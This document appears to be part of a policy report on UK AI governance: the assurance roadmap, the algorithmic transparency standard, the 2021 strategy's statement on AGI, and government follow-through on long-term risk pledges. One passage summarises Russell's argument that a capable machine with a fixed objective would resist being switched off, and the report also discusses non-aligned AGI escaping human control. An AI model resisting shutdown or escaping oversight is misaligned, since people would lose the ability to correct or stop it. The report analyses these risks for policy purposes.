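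DSIT hoped eventually to build the questionnaire into government purchasing. This was the most promising idea, because the state is a very large customer and can set conditions without passing a law. Since 2014 it has required a cyber security certificate, Cyber Essentials, for many government contracts. A questionnaire that suppliers fill in about themselves is much weaker evidence than an independent audit, but it would at least have given them a commercial reason to start.

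DSIT had also promised a plan for independent assurance by the end of 2024. It came out on 3 September 2025, eight months late. Officials had considered three ways to raise quality:

- certify or register the people who do the work, as other professions do
- certify particular processes, such as a firm's method for a bias audit
- accredit whole firms

The government chose to start with the qualifications of individual auditors, rather than with certifying processes or accrediting firms. Certifying processes can be slow and expensive, and could wrongly suggest that experts agree on a method. DSIT noted that a comparable scheme for cyber security products took six months to a year on average, which put off many firms. Accrediting firms requires standards, which were still few and narrow. The choice is defensible, but a qualified auditor still needs criteria to audit against, access to the system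 and a customer, and none of the roadmap's four actions would require a company to hire one.

The first of those actions was to convene a consortium to work towards a profession. The government launched it in June 2026, nine months after announcing it. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the consortium, and its members include BSI, UKAS, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute and Wendy Hall. Two of its tasks come from the other actions, which were to describe the skills that assurers need and to map the information they need from customers. Its third task is to write a voluntary code of ethics. According to BCS, the consortium has an initial term of one year, which would end about six months after the CDEI's five years are up. In September 2026 all three tasks were still in progress, and techUK noted that the industry had no agreed description of skills and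 no professional body.

The fourth action was an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to test highly capable systems. DSIT had already run a smaller scheme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which awarded over £500,000 to four teams working on bias in recruitment and other fields and ended in March 2025. The new fund was to take its first applications in spring 2026, but in its programme for September 2026, techUK still described it as about to open.

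It is unclear how much of the money remains for applicants. In January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, which NPL called "a cornerstone" of the fund. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), values the contract at £10.5 million before VAT over four years from April 2026. NPL received it without a competition. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund. If the whole contract comes out of that sum, about £500,000 is left when VAT is excluded, and nothing when it is included. But the notice does not mention the fund, and in an answer to Parliament in March, Narayan listed the fund and the centre as separate measures, so they may have separate budgets.

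The centre could still be a good use of the money. Assurers cannot compare their results unless they measure the same things in the same way, and NPL has long experience of measurement in other fields. The centre will help companies develop and validate tests, which the CDEI had wanted since 2021, but it will not give a retailer a reason to pay for them.

Industry representatives say demand is now coming from elsewhere. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that investors ask for evidence of assurance before investing, that insurers consider it when deciding what to cover, and that large customers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. This could work where legal duties are absent, since an insurer that pays for AI failures has a reason to check for them. But techUK represents companies that sell assurance, and it gives no figures. It also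 wrote that a profession able to meet the demand credibly "does not yet" exist.

### The transparency standard for public bodies

Ministers were stricter with their own departments. In November 2021 the government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which a public body explains why it uses an algorithmic tool, how the tool works and how it affects decisions. The government publishes the records on a website called *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*. One record covers the tools that the prison and probation service uses to estimate how likely people are to reoffend.

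The standard was voluntary at first, and few bodies used it. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024 and set out the details that December in *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). The requirement also covers other central public bodies that provide services or deal directly with the public. It is policy, not law, but Murray (2026) told Parliament in a ministerial answer, *Government Departments*, that a team must commit to publishing a record before it gets money for a tool.

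Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous twelve months. So only six existed in spring 2024, more than two years after the standard came out. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, counted 125 in spring 2026. Tesseract Academy's undated *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* gives the highest count found, 136 records from 73 public bodies.

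According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March of that year. Nobody knows how many tools they missed because, as Murray acknowledged, there is no central count of the AI tools in use. Departments also write the records about their own tools, and the standard does not require an independent assurer to check them.

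## The statement on artificial general intelligence: wording, origins and reception

In the 2021 strategy's statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), ministers said they took the risk "seriously". This was a real change in the official position, but it committed nobody to any particular action. Because the statement describes an attitude, it is much harder to check than departments' publication of transparency records, which anyone can count. It pleased mainly the researchers who had been asking for something like it.

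### The two passages

The National AI Strategy first discusses AGI in its introduction, under the heading "The longer term". The discussion begins with a warning about predictions. Since the 1950s, excitement about AI had several times given way to "AI winters", because the promised results always seemed to be "about 20 years away".

The National AI Strategy conceded that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept", but said that concern about AI safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". The government would make existing systems its "first focus", but it took "the firm stance" that it was critical to watch how the technology developed, to take the possibility of AGI and "more general AI" seriously, and to "actively direct the technology in a peaceful, human-aligned direction".

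Ministers wrote that full AGI would transform almost every part of life, but that "long before any system 'wakes up'", AI could change the world as much as the car or the internet had. They accepted a responsibility to look at both the "extreme risks that could be made real with AGI" and the threats Britain already faced.

The second passage is a single sentence that opens the governance pillar's discussion of AI risk and safety. In it, the government says it takes seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", a technology that would change Britain and the world in "unforeseeable" ways. The next sentence is about dangers "here and now", such as deepfakes. Ministers did not mention AGI by name again, but they promised to protect the country from "unsafe future versions of the technology itself".

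Ministers took seriously the possibility that someone might build AGI in the introduction, and the risk that it might pursue goals its makers never intended in the governance pillar. The governance pillar's statement is stronger about danger, because someone who expects AGI soon but thinks it will be safe could accept the introduction's statement and reject this one. The introduction is stronger about action, because it refers to directing the technology, which is more than taking it seriously. However, ministers did not explain how they would direct something that private companies were developing and that the Office for AI had no powers over.

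### What the words commit anyone to

The statement gives no date for "long term". In the strategy's summary table, the phrase means the next 12 months and beyond. Ministers can hardly have expected AGI that soon, but they did not say when they did expect it. One official could take the phrase to mean 15 years and another 80. A government should already be hiring experts if AGI is 15 years away, but it could reasonably leave most of the work to its successors if AGI is 80 years away. The phrase could also mean that the consequences would last a long time, however soon they began.

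The strategy also leaves "non-aligned" undefined. In the introduction, ministers wrote "human-aligned", which leaves open whose wishes an AI system should follow when people want different things. An AGI that obeyed a dictator would be aligned with its user but disastrous for everyone else. Ministers dealt with that danger separately, by promising protection from "bad actors using AI". The statement on AGI is about a machine that nobody properly controls, an unusual warning in a government plan for economic growth.

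The main problem with the statement is the word "seriously", which is too vague to check. Ministers promised a white paper for early 2022, and anyone could see by that summer that they had missed the date, but nothing comparable would show that they had stopped taking AGI seriously. They gave no probability, so nobody could compare the risk with that of a pandemic or a flood. They also set aside no money for it and described no event that would make them reconsider. If a company had announced in 2024 that its new system could do most office jobs, ministers could have called an emergency meeting or done nothing, and in either case claimed to be taking the risk seriously.

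The statement is also in some tension with the work that ministers assigned to officials. The National AI Strategy describes the changes that AGI would bring as "unforeseeable", but the Office for AI was to coordinate work to "accurately assess" long-term AI risks. Officials might estimate how likely AGI is without predicting its effects, but an accurate assessment of the risk needs both.

None of the ten numbered actions mentions AGI. The two actions on long-term and catastrophic risks also cover many other risks, such as terrorists using a much less capable system to design a pathogen, so a government could have carried out both without doing any work on AGI. The secretaries of state's opening statements and the executive summary do not mention AGI either.

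### The sources in the footnotes

The statement in the governance pillar has no citation, but the passage in the introduction has three footnotes. The first footnote in the UK Government's web version cites a November 2016 article in MIT Technology Review by Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

Dafoe and Russell wrote *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* in reply to another AI researcher, Oren Etzioni. Etzioni had argued that few experts saw superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a threat to humanity. His evidence was his survey of when researchers expected superintelligent AI. In it, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", which he treated as too far off to worry about.

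Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question about timing. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They preferred a survey by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers directly about the danger. More than half of those who replied thought there was at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be, on balance, bad or catastrophic for humanity.

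They also argued that the case for concern does not depend on a date, because the danger comes from deploying a system that is more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, and the result may be impossible to undo. They warned against confident dismissals by recalling that Lord Rutherford called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In a short reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting a personal attack on Bostrom but still disagreed about many of the details.

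The article supports the sentence that cites it, although it was five years old and took one side in a dispute. A survey of researchers cannot show that their worries are justified, but ministers had claimed only that the concern was not confined to the fringes, and a survey of the most cited researchers is good evidence of that.

Dafoe and Russell's article fits less well with the end of the same passage, where ministers wrote of a system that "wakes up". Dafoe and Russell insisted that a machine does not have to become conscious or malevolent to be dangerous. Ministers put the phrase in inverted commas, perhaps to distance themselves from it, but a reader new to the subject could still come away with the misconception that Dafoe and Russell were trying to correct.

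The second footnote cites Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which explains the problem at length. Researchers usually give a machine a fixed objective and make it as good as possible at achieving it. This works while machines are weak, because people can switch off a machine that has the wrong objective and try again. A much more capable machine might prevent them. Even without hatred of people or a wish to survive for its own sake, a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off.

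Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from how people behave. Such a machine would let its owner switch it off, because it would treat the attempt as evidence that it was doing something wrong. Russell discusses difficulties with the idea, for example that people often act against their own wishes and that one person's wishes conflict with another's.

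Ministers cited Russell's book for the claim about the fringes of the field, which was sensible because Russell co-wrote the leading textbook on AI. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) likewise described the book as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. But a book by one eminent author would not have supported a claim that most of the field was worried, and Russell was arguing against many of his colleagues. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article drawn from the book, disputes the view of some AI researchers that superintelligent AI is impossible.

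Ministers attached the third footnote, the odd one, to the sentence with the "firm stance". It cites *Pioneering a New National Security*, a paper that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had published earlier in 2021. In it, GCHQ explained how it meant to use AI, for instance to detect malicious software or map the networks of people traffickers, and how it would limit bias and protect privacy. In a background chapter, GCHQ wrote that AI engineers would "certainly not" be creating computers that could truly replace humans in the foreseeable future, and that computers with general intelligence, such as HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, remained for now "firmly the stuff of science fiction".

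The paper that ministers cited in support of taking AGI seriously therefore gives readers a reason not to. The drafters may have meant the citation to support only the end of their sentence, about a "human-aligned direction". GCHQ promised to build fairness into its systems and to have them support its analysts' decisions instead of making them. But those are rules for how one agency uses today's software, and they do not help with a machine that is more capable than the people supervising it. The mismatch is awkward because ministers also promised to work with the national security agencies, which include GCHQ, on "more general AI".

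### A new position that cost nothing

The GCHQ paper does little to support the statement, but it is good evidence that the statement was new. The paper described general intelligence as science fiction, and a House of Lords committee had likewise thought in 2018 that the real risks were more mundane. A few months after the GCHQ paper, in September 2021, ministers took the opposite view, writing in a command paper that general intelligence only seemed like science fiction.

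The government had something to lose by including the statement, and leaving it out would have been easier. The strategy was meant to attract investors to an "AI superpower", and telling them that the technology might one day escape human control would do little to further that aim.

The American government had earlier taken the opposite position. A White House report on AI, published in October 2016, concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. Etzioni cited the report as reassuring in his reply to Dafoe and Russell. The EU's draft AI Act of April 2021 did not deal with general-purpose models. These comparisons do not show that Britain was the first country to take the strategy's position, because the White House report was five years old when the UK strategy came out, and a general statement about the future would have been out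 of place in a draft law.

The sceptical reading starts from the fact that ministers could say all this without committing themselves to anything. Kazim, Almeida and colleagues (2021), in their journal review of the strategy, *Innovation and opportunity*, thought that the strategy could be read primarily as a "signalling" document. The sentence on AGI fits that description well. Researchers who worry about AGI could take it as recognition, while companies could ignore it because it imposed no requirements on them. Ministers also did not publicise the sentence at the launch, although governments normally publicise what they consider an important change of policy.

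These readings are compatible. Ministers changed the official position, and the change required nothing of them at the time. It could still be useful, because civil servants who wanted to work on AGI could now cite the government's own statement that the subject was serious, and outsiders could do the same when they asked for money. Whether this had any effect depended on the pledges that follow the statement.

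### Where the statement came from

The strategy does not name the officials who drafted it or identify who wrote the statement on AGI. Ministers thanked the AI Council, respondents to a survey by the Council and the Alan Turing Institute, and others who had shared their views, but did not link any of them to the passages on AGI.

The UK AI Council had called for a national strategy, but its *AI Roadmap*, published in January 2021, does not mention AGI, and none of its 16 recommendations is about catastrophic risk. The closest it comes is a call to plan for "the next 10-50 years". It also recommends teaching the public about AI, partly to protect them from "over-persuasive hype or misplaced fear".

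The UK AI Council heard from people who thought about AGI, including Russell and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, which was trying to build it. The Council thanked both men for their contributions, but its list of contributors does not show what they said. If they raised AGI, the Council left it out of the Roadmap, though it kept consulting people until the strategy came out and could have passed on their views in private.

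The National AI Strategy also draws on the Integrated Review, the government's March 2021 paper on foreign and defence policy. It cites the review on security, prosperity and technical standards, but not in either passage on AGI.

Researchers in Oxford, Cambridge and London have a better claim to have influenced the wording. On 2 June 2021, sixteen weeks before the strategy was published, their report *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) urged the government to prepare for extreme risks. Its eleven authors came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. Of the two lead authors, Mercer ran the think tank, and Toby Ord was a philosopher at the Oxford institute who had advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office.

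At least one minister was already using similar language. Penny Mordaunt, then at the Cabinet Office, had spoken about the need to understand "extreme and existential risks", and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomed her remarks the same week in a post about the new report. She was talking about national resilience in general, and the post does not connect her remarks with the AI strategy.

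The same researchers were also giving evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into how the government assesses and plans for risk. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Written evidence (RSK0063)* argues that official methods of assessing risk should be able to handle global catastrophes, which are harder to assess than floods or terrorist attacks because they are complex and have no precedent. In *Three lines of defence*, Ord proposed that government copy a system common in industry, in which separate teams manage risks, oversee that work and audit it. Both submissions are evidence of what the researchers wanted, but they went to Parliament, not to the Office for AI, and the strategy's drafters may not have read them.

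*Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, another paper from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, cites the finished AI strategy and so could not have influenced it. It does, however, describe *Future Proof* as offering "costed, actionable recommendations" on AI and several other subjects. Officials who wanted ideas about long-term AI risk in the summer of 2021 therefore had a recent set available, from people whom the centre of government already knew.

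Some of the think tank's supporters have since credited *Future Proof* with the passage on AGI. The timing, the subject and Ord's access to government are consistent with this, but the evidence is circumstantial, and the passage cites Dafoe, Russell and GCHQ rather than *Future Proof*. Dafoe had moved to Oxford by then and founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, so the drafters may have known that circle's work. But anyone looking for a respectable source on AI risk in 2021 would soon have found Russell's book.

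Officials could also draw on advice from RUSI, a defence think tank that held discussion sessions for policymakers, practitioners and technologists to help make AI policy more coherent across government. Its stated aims were to share experience, consolidate existing guidance and find ways for AI to improve resilience. These could have included long-term risk, though this was not required.

### How people received it

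Lawyers wrote many of the first detailed guides to the strategy for clients who wanted to know what it would require of them, and the statement on AGI required nothing. Simmons & Simmons' *The UK Government publishes its National AI Strategy* (2021), an October note, covers all three pillars without mentioning AGI. It does refer to the section that begins with the statement, describing it as a detailed consideration of "long-term risks" such as automatically generated misinformation and "locked-in" racial bias.

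Ministers wrote nearly the opposite. They listed misinformation among the dangers "here and now", which they contrasted with the long-term risk of AGI, and they did not mention racial bias in the section. Simmons & Simmons was more interested in the National Security and Investment Act, which ministers named in the same section and which lets them block company takeovers. The firm's clients might well need advice about the Act but did not have to do anything about AGI.

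Other professional readers focused on their own concerns. Clifford Chance's *UK aims to become a global AI superpower* (2021) begins by criticising the government's definitions of AI as imprecise. Kojouri's note for the law firm Mayer Brown, *UK Government publishes National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021), compares the strategy with earlier industrial policy and the European Commission's proposals. On the day of the launch, techUK (2021) welcomed the AI Standards Hub and the new research programme.

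In the specialist press, Global Government Forum's *UK makes bid to become global AI superpower* lists the risks of AI as algorithmic bias, discrimination and the misuse of personal and financial data. Most people working on AI policy in 2021 had these problems in mind, and ministers had also prioritised existing systems.

Effective altruists welcomed the statement. Their movement tries to work out how to do the most good and often ranks AI among the greatest dangers to humanity. Their online discussion of the document was short, and a fair part of it was about the PDF's layout, but they quoted the passages on AGI and catastrophic risk and praised the government for including them. One was surprised by how well informed the document was.

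The most considered response was a joint statement by Toby Ord and the head of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two of the researchers who had been pressing the government on extreme risks. Without using the term AGI, they found it "particularly pleasing" that the strategy recognised the need for rigorous thinking about AI's longer-term challenges, and they commended the government for accepting a responsibility to anticipate and manage the risks.

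Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh had reason to praise the statement, since ministers had promised to work with "leading researchers" on catastrophic risk and both worked at the best-known British institutes in the field. But they did not treat it as an achievement in itself. They picked out the commitments they thought important: horizon scanning, monitoring the progress of AI, research on AI safety, and more computing power for academics. They wrote that the government now had to pay for these in the Spending Review, five weeks away.

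## What was done about long-term risk before 2023

Ministers made nine pledges about long-term and catastrophic risk alongside their statement on AGI. By the end of 2022 they had clearly kept two, both of which relied on an existing department or law. The Ministry of Defence had published its approach to military AI, and ministers had begun to screen takeovers of AI companies. There is almost no public evidence that they acted on the pledges to assess long-term risk and scan the horizon for it.

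### The nine pledges

The UK Government spread these pledges across the strategy's text, its ten numbered actions and its summary table.

| Pledge | Who was to do it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Assess long-term AI safety and risks, including by evaluating government's technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure | Office for AI | None |
| Monitor the progress of AI in a "more precise and timely" way | Not named | None |
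| Set up horizon scanning to make government more aware of AI safety | Not named | 22 March 2022 by the command paper, 22 September 2022 by the web version |
| Work with national security, defence and leading researchers on catastrophic risks | Not named | "12 months and beyond" |
| Consider "narrow and more general AI" as a top-level security issue | Central government and the national security agencies | None |
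| Use the National Security and Investment Act against risky investors | Ministers | "12 months and beyond" |
| Review the approach to emerging technologies in a National Resilience Strategy | Cabinet Office | None |
| Support safety through a research programme's emphasis on AI theory | UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder | "12 months and beyond" for the programme's launch |
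| Publish how defence will develop and use AI | Ministry of Defence | 22 December 2021 |

Unlike horizon scanning, monitoring tracks developments already under way, such as how well new models do in tests. Horizon scanning appears only in the summary table and monitoring only in the text, and neither is among the ten numbered actions.

The numbered action and the summary table also word the pledge on catastrophic risks differently. The table's version includes learning how the public sector can "safely advance AI", and officials could meet much of it by studying how departments should adopt AI. That would do little to "anticipate and prevent" a catastrophe, which is the aim of the numbered action. Both versions only required officials to "understand" what could be done, not to act on what they learned.

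### The progress report of July 2022

In the 2022 Action Plan, the UK Government described progress on seven of the ten governance actions. It left out the revised guidance on AI ethics for public servants, the assessment of long-term risk and the work on catastrophic risk. The plan does not mention AGI, long-term safety or horizon scanning. Ministers said that their governance work over the following year would concentrate on the white paper and on standards.

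This is weaker evidence than it looks. Ministers organised the plan by what departments had done, not by what the strategy had promised. Whittaker found it hard to match the two in *UK's National AI Strategy and governance*, a review for the law firm Burges Salmon. By the web version's dates, ministers also had two months left to set up horizon scanning. The promised annual updates could have filled the gaps, but the UK Government page for the plan lists none.

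Some of the work in the Action Plan relates to the pledges. The digital department had started a review of Britain's future computing needs, and the Alan Turing Institute had studied what AI researchers needed from the country's digital infrastructure. The strategy had made "the value of research infrastructure" part of the assessment of long-term risk, so officials could fairly have counted both towards the pledges. But ministers reported them under investment, as ways to help innovators, and did not connect them with safety.

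The monitoring the government reported was economic. The Office for AI had commissioned estimates of how many businesses would adopt AI and what they would spend on it, and the government was gathering data on the size of the AI industry. These figures would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous, because one company can train a far more capable model without any change in the number of AI companies or their customers.

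Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh had urged ministers to use the Spending Review to fund the government's safety commitments. The Treasury provided £117 million for centres that train doctoral students in AI, doubled the number of one kind of research fellowship, and extended tax relief to companies' spending on data and cloud computing. But the plan lists no money for assessing long-term risk, and no separate budget or staffing figure for that work has been found.

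### "Hypothetical" risks in the 2022 policy paper

On the same day, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published its outline of how Britain would regulate AI. It wanted regulators to focus on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". This wording groups hypothetical risks with low ones, but a hypothetical risk can be very large. A 1% chance of an accident that would kill a million people amounts to 10,000 deaths on average, far more than most everyday harms that regulators deal with.

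The department left new risks to separate regulators partly because it thought they were unlikely to develop "in a consistent way across the entire economy". That is a fair assumption about biased recruitment software or faulty medical devices, but it does not hold for AGI, which could cause trouble in every sector at once.

Near the end of the paper, however, the department said it would have to consider how to ensure effective horizon scanning, so that its approach could deal with "both immediate and long-term risks". This need not contradict the advice to regulators. Regulators could sensibly handle current harms while a team at the centre of government watched for larger ones. But that would require a central team, which the department was still only considering four months after the command paper's deadline.

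The policy paper also changed the purpose of horizon scanning from the 2021 aim of making government more aware of AI safety to keeping the regulatory framework up to date. Whether it went ahead now depended on a white paper that was running late.

Officials were evidently following AI research, as the policy paper mentions the image generator DALL·E 2 and DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, both then only a few months old. For models that generate text and images, it lists the possible problems for regulators as breaches of security and privacy, offensive or harmful output, and the repetition of biases. The list was reasonable for the models of mid-2022, but it doesn't cover what more capable successors might do, which a team working on long-term risk would have asked about.

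### What ministers told Parliament

In February 2023 an MP asked what assessment the government had made of "the safety of human-level machine learning systems" and what it was doing to support safety research. Paul Scully, the junior minister who replied on 20 February, cited no assessment. He wrote about the coming white paper, the AI Standards Hub and the plan for an assurance industry. He also said the government's approach would "look for ways to ensure effective horizon scanning", five months after the later of the two deadlines for horizon scanning had passed.

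The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was two days old when the MP asked, which may partly explain why the answer was so general. But the department had taken over the Office for AI, the unit that was supposed to coordinate the assessment. If there had been an assessment that wasn't secret, the minister would probably have mentioned it.

That June, Scully told Parliament that the white paper "proposes a range of new central functions", including horizon scanning. A ministerial answer to the House of Lords describes cross-sector risk assessment as another new function. If both were new proposals in 2023, officials had probably not set them up in 2022, at least not in the form promised. This is the best evidence that the pledges lapsed, because it comes from the government itself and does not rely on an omission from a document.

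The Government Office for Science had long run a general programme on future developments, and the Defence Safety Authority, which regulates safety in the armed forces, was tracking how AI capabilities developed. Neither was responsible for making the whole government aware of AI safety.

### The Ministry of Defence and existential risk

The Ministry of Defence went further than any civilian department. In June 2022, almost six months late, it published two papers. The shorter one, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), fulfilled the promise to explain how defence would use AI. It deals with dangers from the armed forces' own systems, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, and uncertainty about who is responsible for a decision a commander makes on a machine's advice.

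The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) contains the clearest official reference found from this period to existential risk from AI, meaning a risk that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. The ministry said it had to keep a broad view of AI's dangers, "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise". It planned to follow trends in AI through its science programme and outside experts. It also planned to use wargames and imagined scenarios to help the National Science and Technology Council, a new committee of senior ministers, understand what those trends might mean.

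This was more specific than anything the Office for AI published on the subject, but it was a small part of a long document about getting AI into military use quickly. The ministry listed four immediate priorities, none of which concerned extreme risks: better data, a new Defence AI Centre, its approach to responsible use, and plans for developing the technology.

The ministry was also concerned with a different danger from the one in the AGI statement. A chart in its strategy places "general AI" among the technologies behind highly autonomous systems, which make independent decisions "within human-defined goals". A non-aligned AGI would be dangerous because it would not keep to such goals. Elsewhere the ministry wrote that AI "is not itself a threat" but that adversaries might use it to do more harm. In 2021 ministers had promised protection from both adversaries and unsafe versions "of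 the technology itself".

The ministry made one firm commitment, which was to maintain "human political control" of Britain's nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. This guards against a catastrophe in which machines escalate a crisis faster than people can follow, a risk that exists even without AGI.

Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues wrote in *The UK Defence AI Strategy* that they had commented on parts of earlier drafts of these papers and had been working with the ministry on how to reduce the risks of military AI. The seven researchers came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Centre for the Governance of AI, the same small circle that had pressed for attention to extreme risks in 2021. They counted the sentence on existential risk among the commitments that reflected their recommendations.

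People who advise governments have some reason to overstate their influence, but Whittlestone and colleagues also found it unclear how the ministry would recognise extreme risks in practice, since this takes different expertise from spotting everyday faults. They offered to support an advisory panel on the subject and recommended the "three lines" system of risk management that Ord had proposed for government as a whole.

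Their account shows that officials worked with defence and leading researchers on catastrophic risks, as the strategy had promised, but this work concerned military uses of AI. Nothing published suggests that anyone in government was doing similar work on the civilian companies closest to building AGI.

### The power to block takeovers

The National Security and Investment Act took effect in January 2022. It lets ministers examine deals that give someone control of a sensitive company or technology, and block them or impose conditions. In 17 fields, including AI, a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company. For AI, this duty covers companies that work on identifying or tracking people, objects and events, on advanced robotics, or on cyber security. Ministers can also examine deals outside these fields.

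In July 2022 Kwarteng, as business secretary, blocked a deal under the Act for the first time. He stopped a Chinese company from licensing camera technology that the University of Manchester had developed and that might have had military uses.

Ministers therefore kept this pledge, but it had little to do with non-aligned AGI. The Act deals with who controls a technology and gives ministers no say over what a company develops with its own staff. It could not be applied to Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, which was trying to build AGI, because it covers only deals completed since November 2020. A system that escaped its makers' control would also be dangerous whoever owned the company. The Act was suitable for what the strategy had promised, which was only to use it against "a small number of potentially concerning actors".

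### The resilience strategy

The planned National Resilience Strategy seemed a more promising place to address long-term risk. It was to cover how Britain prepares for emergencies of every kind, and the minister in charge, Penny Mordaunt, had already linked it to AI in July 2021, when she spoke of the need to understand "the prospects of humanity against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk quotes her as naming Ord's institute in Oxford as the kind of organisation that could help.

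Mordaunt moved to the trade department in September 2021, a few days before the AI strategy came out. The Cabinet Office was still taking evidence on the resilience strategy, and *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021) urged it to pay more attention to global catastrophic risks, including those from AI.

The UK Government published its *Resilience Framework* on 19 December 2022. The main change for long-term risk was to the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's confidential analysis of the most serious risks facing Britain. A House of Lords committee had complained that the assessment neglected anything unlikely to happen within two years. According to the framework, officials updated the assessment in 2022 with a new method that looked further ahead, considered several scenarios for each risk and covered slow-moving dangers as well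 as sudden ones.

The assessment's longer time horizon was five years for some risks. In its *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomed the change but called for 15 to 25 years for catastrophic and existential risks that build up slowly, and perhaps a separate register for them. With a five-year limit, an official in 2022 would include AGI only if they thought someone might build it by 2027, and GCHQ had written in 2021 that this would not happen in the foreseeable future. AGI could therefore have been left out of the assessment because of the time limit, without anyone deciding that the risk was small.

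The Centre for Long-Term Resilience also thought that extreme risks from AI, climate change and biology should feature more prominently, as the Cabinet Office had originally wanted. The think tank exists to argue for attention to such risks, so it was likely to want more, but Mordaunt's remarks support its point about the original plan. The centre also welcomed the promise that every risk, including catastrophic ones, would have a clear owner in government, which the AI strategy had not provided.

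AI became more visible in this work later. In his foreword to the UK Government's December 2023 update on the framework, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden mentioned early misuse of AI among the dangers of the past year. The government's 2025 *Chronic Risks Analysis* has a section on the use and capability of AI.

### Research on AI theory

The pledge on research is the hardest to assess, because AI theory only partly overlaps with AI safety. Theory might explain why a neural network gives the answers it does, or when it will fail on unfamiliar data. Both would help people keep AI systems under control. But better theory can also help engineers build more powerful systems, so a research programme that emphasises theory is not necessarily about safety.

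The Action Plan does not mention the programme by name. Ministers wrote that they would "reinforce our academic excellence" in fundamental AI. Under governance they reported £8.5 million from the Arts and Humanities Research Council for work on ethics and regulation, and £1 million for research on fairness in the use of data through an international body, the Global Partnership on AI. Scully cited the same £8.5 million when the MP asked about support for safety research. Such work can help people decide how AI should be used, but it is not technical research on keeping a very capable system to its intended goals. The doctoral training centres received nearly 14 times that £8.5 million, and some of their students may have worked on safety. UKRI had also been funding research on trustworthy autonomous systems since before the strategy.

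### What may have happened in private

No assessment of long-term AI risk from these fifteen months has come to light in the Action Plan, the policy paper, the defence papers or ministers' answers to Parliament, and no Office for AI official appears to have described one. Someone may still have written one. The National Security Risk Assessment of 2022 is confidential and may discuss AI. The intelligence agencies seldom publish anything, and the only AI governance work that the Action Plan attributes to GCHQ is a set of internal rules for using AI.

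Such work can easily stay hidden. The public knows that outside researchers commented on drafts of the defence papers mainly because seven of them wrote about it. Officials at the Office for AI may have had similar conversations with people who have not written about them. The pledge to consider AI as a top-level security issue is especially hard to check because it would be fulfilled in the kind of meetings governments keep secret.

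Secrecy is a poor explanation for the missing horizon scanning. The scanning was meant to make the whole government more aware of AI safety, and a team that few officials had heard of could hardly do that. Ministers also had good reason to mention it when Parliament asked, but they described it as a proposal.

### Why so little followed

The best-supported explanation is that most of these pledges did not require anyone to produce anything. Nearly all the governance commitments that specified a product had led to something by the end of 2022. The assurance roadmap, the transparency standard, the Standards Hub and the defence papers had all appeared, and the white paper had an outline. The pledges to coordinate, monitor and understand did not specify a product, and most had no deadline or budget.

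This comparison is partly unfair, because a commitment to publish something always leaves more evidence than one to understand something. Horizon scanning is a better test, because it had a deadline and the government's own later statements show that it was missing. It had no named owner or published budget.

Ministers could have made firmer commitments. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Ord had proposed to a House of Lords committee that the government set up named units for extreme risks. One, within UKRI, would commission research on dangers from AI and biology. Another, in the Cabinet Office or the Treasury, would make sure the government's risk management covered extreme risks. If ministers had accepted these proposals, anyone could have checked a year later whether the units existed, who ran them and what they cost.

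The regulatory approach is also an explanation with good support in the documents. The policy paper steered regulators away from hypothetical risks and made horizon scanning part of the design of the new framework. When the MP asked about human-level AI, Scully replied that the government was concerned with "real risks" from the ways people use AI, not with the technology itself. His reply did not address the question, but it suggests that officials had come to see AI safety mainly as a matter for regulators. The sector approach did not prevent work on long-term risk, however, because the Office for AI could have written an assessment without involving regulators.

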